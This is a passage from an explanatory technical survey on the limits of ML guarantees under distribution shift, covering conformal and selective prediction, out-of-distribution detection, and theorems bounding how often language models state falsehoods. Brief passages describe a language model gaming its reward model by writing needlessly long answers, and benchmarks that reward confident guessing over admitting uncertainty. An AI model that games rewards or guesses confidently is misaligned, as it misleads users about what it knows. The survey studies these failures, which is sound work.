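L is hard to find. Gokavarapu and colleagues calculate it from the loss function and the network's weights, but the probability of an error also depends on how quickly the correct diagnosis changes with the input. If a network labels every photograph "harmless", its output never changes, so their formula gives L = 0 and rules out any increase in error, even at a clinic where every patient has cancer. A valid certificate therefore also needs an assumption about the disease.

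*Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the loss on the worst distribution within a radius r of the training data, as measured by the declared distance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with plain training. For plain training, the paper's bound on the extra loss in the target grows in proportion to the size of the shift, and the paper gives an example in which no better dependence is possible. For robust training, only the part of the shift beyond r adds to the bound, but a larger r makes the predictor more cautious and adds a separate penalty.

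Choosing r requires some knowledge of the shift. Li and colleagues found that robust optimisation works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. *Robust satisficing* can do better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. This method sets an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can grow with distance from the training data.

Sometimes training itself causes the shift. Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. These new responses may be unlike any that people compared. Zhao gives the example of raters who prefer detailed answers because short ones leave out important caveats. The reward model learns that longer is better, and the language model learns to produce needlessly long answers. Developers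 usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits the shift but does not guarantee that the reward model correctly scores the responses the language model still produces.

### Learners that may reject the new data

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, then either returns a predictor or rejects the target data. If it returns a predictor, the target error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it must return one with probability at least 1 − δ. The basic version assumes that one predictor in the class is perfect in both environments.

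One of their methods averages the measurements, their squares and their products in each set of inputs, and rejects if any average differs too much between the two sets. If the averages match closely, two simple polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target, so a polynomial fitted to the source labels also works on the target. Another method uses the source data to locate the boundary between the classes very precisely, then rejects if too many target inputs fall in the narrow zone where the class is still uncertain.

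These methods need an assumption about the source inputs, such as that they follow a bell-shaped distribution, but none about the target inputs. Some classes of functions also become much harder to learn. For *monotone* functions of d yes-or-no measurements, where changing a measurement from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no", ordinary learning takes about 2^√d steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. Testable learning takes at least about 2^d. For 100 measurements, that is roughly a thousand steps compared with 10^30.

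A learner can satisfy the definition and still be of little use, because it may reject a dataset over a tiny, harmless difference. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) therefore requires it to accept when the two distributions are moderately close. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects rejecting a whole dataset with abstaining on single inputs. Abstaining on single inputs would let a clinic use the program for the patients it suits.

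If no predictor is perfect in both environments, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. In the example with odd and even points, the two sets of inputs are so similar that a tolerant learner could well accept the target data. If the even points are all cancers, λ is 99.8%, and the predictor could get every one of them wrong without violating the learner's guarantee.

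## Guarantees for single predictions and unfamiliar inputs

A model's error rate across a whole clinic is a poor guide to whether its answer for the next patient is right. Engineers would prefer a component that signals, case by case, when its answer may be wrong, so that a person or a backup system can take over. It could give a range of answers instead of one, decline to answer when its confidence is low, or flag inputs unlike its training data. Each approach comes with guarantees, but they are weaker than they first appear.

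### Conformal prediction

Suppose a program predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the doctor wants a range that contains the true result 90% of the time. *Conformal prediction* can turn any such program into one that gives ranges. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the simplest version:

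1. Set aside 99 patients with known results whom the program did not see in training.
2. Score each of them by the gap between the predicted and the actual result.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, say 6 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus the threshold. If the program predicts a drop of 12, the range is 6 to 18.

The guarantee requires only that the 100 patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. If it holds, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains the true result if the score is among the 90 smallest, which happens with probability 90% (or slightly more if there are ties). This argument doesn't depend on any facts about the program or about blood pressure. A bad program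 produces large scores and therefore wide ranges, but those ranges still contain the true result 90% of the time.

For n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If this rank exceeds n, the range is infinite. A finite range therefore requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 cases for a 90% target, 999 for 99.9%, and almost a billion for a miss rate of one in a billion. The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration patients. For a particular set of 99 patients, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and for a set of 9,999 by about 0.3 points.

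When there are only a few possible answers, the method scores each one and returns the set of those below the threshold. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested such sets on programs that classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. If each stage misses the right answer 10% of the time, the whole chain can miss it up to 20% of the time, so each stage needs a stricter target.

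Li also tested classifiers on traffic from a different dataset than the one used to calibrate them, which breaks exchangeability. In all 12 tests, none of the prediction sets contained the right answer, even though the classifier's top answer was right up to 78% of the time. Its confidence had dropped so far that almost no answer passed the threshold, and at least 96% of the sets were empty. An operator could notice the empty sets without labels, but a shift that left the sets looking normal would be harder to spot.

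### Average and individual coverage

Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 5% of patients are under 25, and the ranges never contain their true results. If the ranges contain the true result for about 94.7% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 90%, and the guarantee holds. This overall rate is called *marginal coverage*. A doctor would prefer *conditional coverage*, a 90% chance that the range contains the true result for each patient, given that patient's own measurements.

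Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. Any method with this guarantee gives ranges of infinite expected length for almost every input, except those common enough to recur exactly.

The proof uses two indistinguishable worlds, as in the case of the clinic's patients with dark skin. It considers one patient whose measurements are so precise that nobody else matches them exactly. The second world differs from the first only in that the drug lowers blood pressure by exactly 300 mmHg in a tiny group of patients around this one. If the group is small enough, the data will almost certainly include none of its members, so the method receives the same data in both worlds. In the second world, the patient's range must include 300 at least 90% of the time, so it must do so in the first world too. The same argument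 works for any other number, so every number must be in the range at least 90% of the time, which makes the range's expected length infinite.

A method can meet the requirement without using the data, by reporting all possible numbers 90% of the time and an empty range otherwise. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility differently, by treating conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a larger family of distributions. Estimating the average result for patients with given measurements, instead of one patient's result, does not avoid the problem. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median.

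The theorem depends on distributions as strange as the one with the 300 mmHg group, and a doctor may be willing to rule those out. It also does not apply if the program describes patients only by sex and age bracket, because many patients then share the same description.

### What weaker guarantees cost

Barber and colleagues considered requiring 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, including arbitrary groups that no dataset could identify. A simple way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges then miss 0.5% of patients, and even if all of them belong to one such group, they make up at most 10% of it. If the program's errors follow a bell curve, the ranges are about 71% wider than they would be with 90% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues proved that, when the measurements are continuous, essentially no method can do better.

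Naming the groups in advance makes the problem much easier. If the groups do not overlap, engineers can calibrate each one separately. For a group that makes up 5% of patients, they need about 180 calibration patients in total to get the minimum of nine from that group, and about 2,000 to get 99. If the groups overlap, a method from the same paper gives each patient the widest range that any of their groups requires.

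The amount of data needed then depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups. One natural collection contains every group of patients within some distance of a central point. With D measurements per patient, its VC dimension is D + 1. For photographs with 150,528 pixel values, nothing better than the 99.5% approach is possible with up to about 75,000 examples, at least if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. When the number of examples is far larger than the VC dimension, the ranges come close to the best that this type of method could achieve if it knew the true distribution.

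Assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the measurements also helps, but the curse of dimensionality applies again. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a method whose error in conditional coverage shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(2s + D)) for n examples, D measurements and smoothness s. With s = 2, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data for two measurements and 128 times as much for ten, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not ensure any particular coverage for a given dataset.

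*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) instead bounds how many inputs can have poor coverage, without identifying them or making assumptions about the distribution. The simplest bound uses Markov's inequality. If the ranges miss 10% of patients overall, at most 20% of patients can have a 50% or higher chance of being missed. A tighter bound uses the variance of coverage across patients, which Colombo shows how to estimate. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the limit falls from 20% to about 1.5%.

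### Selective prediction

Many systems need a single answer or none. A *selective predictor* answers when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Its *precision* is the share of its answers that are right, and its *answer rate* is the share of inputs that it answers. (Researchers usually call the answer rate "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of a range.)

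Engineers can certify the precision by checking the answered cases in fresh labelled data, as they would for any other detector. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often such a test will succeed. Suppose the target is 90% precision with 95% confidence, and the true precision is 95%. With 179 answered examples, the engineers have an 80% chance of certifying the target. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 examples per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true precision is only 91%, it takes 13,407 per group, or about 670,000 in total, because 91% is much harder to distinguish from 90% than 95% is.

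Raising the target can stop a system that seemed to work well from answering. Priye and colleagues certified a single threshold for each of four systems and measured the share of inputs each system could answer.

| System | Accuracy without abstention | Answer rate at 70% target | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 89% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Skin-lesion classification | 86% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
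| Tool calls by a language model | 83% | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Recommendations | 76% | 100% | 65% | 32% |

These certificates assume that the conditions of use match the certification data. Priye and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch on a program that sorts customer requests into categories. In the original data, 6.25% of the requests fitted no category. When this share rose to 30%, precision fell from the certified 90% to 75.3%. Reweighting the data with the true new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the program then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 86.7%, below the target.

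They also simulated a concept shift, which reweighting cannot correct, by turning a share of the confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. When the share was 5%, recalibrating on new labels brought precision to 91.3% and cut the answer rate to 51.7%. At 10%, the program could not certify any threshold and abstained on every request. A monitor that checked labels for 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

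A better confidence score makes violations of a target error rate rarer but does not prevent them. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options, with a target error rate of 10% among the answered cases. On shifted data, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when they used a score that combined several signs of uncertainty, compared with 5 to 15 when they used the model's highest stated probability.

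A third method answered only when a conformal set contained exactly one option, and its error rate exceeded the target in 9 to 14 tests. Shift is only part of the reason, because misses can be concentrated among the cases the method answers. If half of all sets contain one option and every miss falls among them, a 10% miss rate overall means that 20% of the answers are wrong. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they report only how often each method failed.

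### Requiring a minimum answer rate

A system that abstains on almost everything can have excellent precision. In *PQ learning*, a framework from 2020, a learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and may abstain on individual inputs. It must make few errors on the target and abstain rarely on the source. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits this framework with showing how abstention avoids the hardness of learning under arbitrary shift. At the clinic, the learner could satisfy this definition while abstaining on every photograph of dark skin, and 30% of the patients would still need a doctor.

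An operator may therefore also require the program to answer, say, at least half of the new cases. Liu, Qiao and colleagues studied this requirement under covariate shift in *Certify or Refuse* (2026). Certifying the error rate requires labelled source data, and certifying the answer rate requires unlabelled target data. Near the limit of what is possible, halving the margin requires about four times as much of both kinds of data. If the engineers know only an upper limit on how much more common any input has become, no procedure works for every such shift, however much data it has.

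In 1,024 simulated settings, a method given the exact change in the mix of inputs issued 583 certificates, while a method that estimated the change issued 8. All of these certificates were correct. The researchers then tried to certify a question-answering system under a shift from Wikipedia passages to news articles, but their method did not issue a certificate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

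Confidence scores can also fail on inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. *Out-of-distribution detection* aims to flag such inputs before the program acts on them. This is difficult because a detector usually learns only from familiar examples.

Engineers can control a detector's false alarms using only familiar examples. If they set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of held-out familiar inputs, it will flag about 5% of new familiar inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proves this kind of guarantee for its own detector and notes that balancing false alarms against misses would also require unfamiliar examples.

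In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined when a learner can also keep misses low. They required the learner's error to approach that of the best detector in its class, whatever share of the inputs it meets in use is unfamiliar. They proved that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

To see why, suppose that, in an extreme case, unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones. A detector that flags nothing has an error rate of 1% if unfamiliar inputs make up 1% of the total, and a detector that flags everything has the same error rate if they make up 99%. As with the clinic's two indistinguishable worlds, the training data are the same in both cases, so the learner's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

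Detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain impossible even if they never overlap with familiar ones. They could fall in any gap between the familiar inputs, and a hypothesis class with a finite VC dimension cannot represent every possible boundary. Fang and colleagues proved that ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it provides little practical assurance.

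Fang and colleagues also found that, if there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one detector in the class is close to the best for all the unfamiliar distributions that might accompany it. In practice, this condition is more likely to hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the theory to the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

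Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the learner return any detector and use as much data as each distribution requires. They proved that even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance apart. The learner then accepts every input within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms decrease as the training examples fill in the familiar region. When each input consists of many measurements, filling in that region can take an enormous number of examples. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if there is a limit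 on how abruptly the probability of inputs changes.

### Why practical detectors miss

Most practical detectors reuse a trained classifier and flag an input if the classifier is uncertain or if its internal features for that input are far from those for the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither test measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The classifier can be uncertain about an ambiguous photograph of a familiar animal, and its features for a new animal can be close to those for the training data.

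Features from a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had never required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. This limit applies to one family of methods and is not fundamental, because the photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet. Selecting the features that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In one network, however, the features that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Engineers who do not know which unfamiliar inputs a network will receive cannot tell which features to select. Larger models and training on examples of unfamiliar images did not remove the underlying problem.

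Benchmarks can also understate how well a detector works. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the classifier's own training classes as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911. Some detectors also update their thresholds on unlabelled data during use, so unfamiliar inputs can gradually distort the threshold used to detect them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that removing suspicious examples provably helps little when the familiar inputs are also drifting, and corrects the threshold instead.

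A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 inputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones. The person or backup system that takes over would handle about 55 familiar inputs for every unfamiliar one.

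## Lower bounds on false statements by generative models

Unlike a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of answers, a language model writes its own, and some of them are plausible but false. Researchers call these *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Several theorems set lower bounds on how often such errors occur, but each depends on conditions that developers can partly change.

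### Missing mass

No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a learner cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training data. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source of the training data is missing from that data. Nobody can observe it directly, but the *Good–Turing estimate* approximates it by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data by the total number of mentions, n. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

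To see why the estimate works, suppose a fact has probability q of appearing in each independent draw. The chance that it is absent from n draws and appears in the next is q(1 − q)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n draws is nq(1 − q)^(n−1). The estimate divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by n, so this fact contributes q(1 − q)^(n−1) on average, which almost equals q(1 − q)^n if the fact is rare. Summing q(1 − q)^n over all facts gives the expected missing mass, and summing q(1 − q)^(n−1) gives the expected estimate, whatever the distribution. For a particular sample, the gap between the missing mass and the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

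Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times. Five hundred famous people account for 8,000 of these mentions, and 2,000 other people have one mention each. Dividing the single mentions by the total gives an estimate of 2,000/10,000, or 20%, so about one in five new mentions will give a birthday that is not in the data. The estimate is the same even if the model has memorised all 2,000 single mentions, because they are used only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing.

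Collecting more text does not necessarily lower this figure. Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows.

### Why calibrated models produce falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model produces false statements at a rate about equal to the missing mass. Their theorem covers a model that generates text without a prompt. They assume that the training documents are independent and that each contains at most one fact, which is always true. They also assume that plausible false statements far outnumber true ones and that, given the training data, every statement absent from it is equally likely to be true.

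Calibration has a special meaning here. Take all the statements that the model produces with some given probability. If the model is calibrated, the average probability of those statements in the source is the same. With probability at least 99% over the training data, the theorem gives

false share of output ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

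If 20% of the source's facts are missing from the data, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must be statements that are not in the data. The model has no basis for favouring the true statements among these, and since the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of that 20% is false.

The third term can make the bound useless. For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The bound works better for facts with many parts, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why, because the number of false combinations is enormous. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about such lunches appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

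The theorem does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear many times. Publishers, authors and indexes all list the same article, so the missing mass for references should be small. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have been fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented court cases. Kalai and Vempala conclude that such errors have other causes, perhaps limited memory, and that different architectures or training methods might remove them. They also warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

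### Generation is harder than classification

Kalai and colleagues found a more general argument by turning a generator into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The source produces statements with distribution p and never produces an error, while the model produces statements with distribution g.

The classifier has to decide whether a statement is valid. Half of its test cases come from the source, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. It accepts a statement if g is above 1/|E|. Let c be its error rate and A the set of statements it accepts. Then

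g(E) ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − |g(A) − p(A)|.

Here g(E) is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces statements in A and how often the source does.

Because the test is half valid and half false, 2c is the share of the source's text that the classifier rejects plus the share of E that it accepts. Each accepted error makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so the second share is no larger than the accepted errors' share of the output. Apart from miscalibration, the first share equals the share of the model's output that the classifier rejects. This rejected output consists of errors and valid statements. The rejected valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, since each has probability at most 1/|E|. Adding the limits on the two shares gives the bound.

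Suppose the source mentions 1,000 people equally often, and the training data contain the birthdays of 800. A model picks a person at random and gives the right date if that person is among the 800, or a random date otherwise. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 possible errors. Each possible statement about the other 200 people has probability 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the true ones. It rejects 20% of the source's text and accepts no errors, so c is 10%. Miscalibration is zero, and the bound is 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

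A model that only repeated the 800 known birthdays would make no errors. All of its output would be accepted statements, which make up only 80% of the source. Its miscalibration would then be 20 percentage points, and the bound would fall below zero.

This model avoids errors, but *pretraining*, the first stage of training, discourages it. In this stage, developers adjust a model to give real text a high probability. If the model gives the statements in A too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up fits the text better, so training tends to remove the mismatch. *Post-training*, which turns the result into a useful assistant, has other goals. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

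Kalai and colleagues also proved a version for models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then for arbitrary facts, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

For a calibrated model with s = 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the lower bound on the error rate is 7.7% with a million training examples and 18.0% with 100 million. With 100 million examples, some calibrated learner has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the bound cannot be raised much.

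The same reduction covers errors due to a poor model. A *trigram* model is limited by its architecture because it predicts each word from only the previous two. It must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" identically, so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, reliably counts letters.

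### Novelty instead of calibration

The model that repeated only known birthdays was not calibrated, and it also never said anything new. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it avoided false statements because it said nothing new, not because it was uncalibrated. They define the *innovation rate* as the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data. They keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but do not require calibration.

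Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements among a million plausible ones. Any unseen statement then has at most about a 0.1% chance of being true, so any that the model produces is almost certainly false. Das and Srivastava's theorem implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new output is false. If 10% of its output is new, at least 9.8% of all its output is false, however much training data it had. A model that only repeats its training data makes no errors, because those data are all true.

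Their bound in terms of missing mass is much weaker, because it divides the missing mass by the number of true statements plus one. With 1,000 true statements and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees only that at least about 0.02% of the model's statements are false, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

The claim that new statements are nearly always false depends on the assumption that nothing in the data helps to identify unseen truths. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, computer programs or proofs, where a new statement can follow from known rules. The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source can produce it. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it correctly added two numbers that Wikipedia never adds.

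Das and Srivastava tested the connection on n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share judged not to be reviews. This is weak evidence about modern language models, because they can produce new sentences that make sense.

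### Limited memory

The theorems so far concern facts missing from the training data. A model may also have too little memory for the facts it has seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that judges whether a statement belongs to a stored list of facts. They assume that the facts are random and rare among plausible statements. They also assume that the model only has to recognise facts it has seen, so missing mass is not an obstacle.

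A model that accepts every stored fact and at most a share f of the false statements needs about log₂(1/f) bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits for f = 1% and 20 bits for f = one in a million. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, a model with 6.6 bits per fact accepts about 10,000 falsehoods per fact, and one with 20 bits accepts about one.

Guo and Li proved that a model with too little memory to store every fact minimizes the logarithmic loss common in training by giving every fact high confidence and some falsehoods the same confidence, rather than by forgetting some facts or expressing doubt about all of them. No confidence threshold can then separate those falsehoods from the facts. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger language models fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books.

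Limited capacity could explain why models make up details of references that appear many times in their training data. Even a model with billions of parameters also needs them for grammar, reasoning and everything else, which may leave little room for any one kind of arbitrary fact.

### Generating a language without identifying it

Researchers have also studied whether a learner that sees more and more examples eventually stops making mistakes. In this work, a *language* is a set of strings, and the learner sees only strings from the language. An adversary chooses their order but must eventually list them all. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that, in general, no learner can identify the language. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a learner can still generate new strings that belong to it. Das and Srivastava describe this contrast.

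An adversary who chooses the examples can prevent a learner from ever identifying the language they come from. Suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. The adversary lists numbers from 0 upwards until the learner guesses "0 and above". It then adds −1 and continues until the learner guesses "−1 and above", and so on. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the adversary ends up listing every integer, and the learner never settles on the right answer, "all integers". If at some stage the learner never makes that guess, the adversary goes on listing that stage's language, and the learner never identifies it.

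Generating is easy by comparison. The learner adds one to the largest number it has seen, and the result is always new and correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for any list of candidate languages, provided each is infinite.

The generator in this example never produces a number below the ones it has seen, so its output is valid but narrow. A generator that eventually covered the whole language and nothing else would have identified the language, which Gold's argument rules out. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas studied this trade-off between validity and breadth in 2025. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid strings or misses part of the valid range. These theorems give no error rate and do not limit how long the learner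 may take.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable for every language model that a computer can run. Their proof constructs a world in which the model fails. They number the stages of the model's training and the possible questions, and for each question they choose a correct answer that differs from the model's answers at every stage up to that question's number. At stage 1,000, the model is wrong on question 1,000 and all later ones, so it makes infinitely many errors however long it trains.

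Suzuki and colleagues replied that infinitely many errors can have a negligible total probability. For any fixed distribution over the questions, some finite set of them accounts for at least 99.9% of what users ask. A system that stored the right answers to that set would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, even if it failed on every other question. Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. This may require far more data than anyone has, and the missing mass indicates how much a given dataset lacks.

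In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) raises other objections to the 2024 argument. Real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them. The proof also allows only one correct answer per question, so it counts "I don't know" as an error.

He still thinks hallucination is inevitable, because the future may not resemble the training data, and any generalisation can then fail. This is the problem of induction and distribution shift again. It rules out a guarantee of no errors but does not imply any particular error rate. A second model trained to catch the errors would have the same difficulty, because it must also generalise.

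### Abstention, retrieval and scoring

A system can avoid hallucination altogether if it answers few enough questions. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is badly calibrated as a language model, so the lower bounds do not apply to it. Its weakness, as in selective prediction, is a low answer rate. Xu illustrates this weakness with a machine that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, but refuses to work out 1 × 2.

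Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering, can supply facts that were missing from the training data. It also eases the memory limit that Guo and Li studied, because the facts no longer have to fit in the model's weights. But a search may find nothing useful, and retrieval does not help with errors such as miscounting letters. In either case, the model must still guess or abstain.

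Most tests reward guessing, so a developer who optimises a model for them trains it to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while one that answers "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of right-or-wrong grading. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a reasonable answer that contained a hallucination.

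They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability r of being right then expects to earn

r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when r is above t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right earns half a point on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right loses a whole point. Because the target is in the instructions, a single model can do well at every target by adjusting when it abstains. With a hidden target, developers would have to guess how cautious to make the model.

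### Error rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't change it. This corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, although Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy.

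Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which is about 57% for Fable 5.2. The lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

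This rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, and it can be misleading on its own. If Fable 5.2 learned the right answers to the 9% of questions that it did not answer, its rate would rise to 100% without it giving any more wrong answers. A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, on a model with only about a billion parameters.

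More guessing can also offset the effect of greater knowledge on a model's net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% in Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% in Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, and the net score stayed at about 43. Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream rankings to stop rewarding such guesses, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists this test as one component of the company's overall index.

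None of these figures tests the lower bounds directly. The theorems apply to calibrated models and to questions that are as common in use as in the training data, whereas this test uses post-trained models and difficult questions. The 4% rate does show that a model can abstain on most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

Models also make mistakes on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time it is asked. The best model scored 92.4%, so it failed at least once on about one question in 13. Missing mass is an unlikely explanation, because easy questions mostly concern common facts or simple rules. The theorems in this section don't rule out eliminating these errors.

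## Limits from computation and logic

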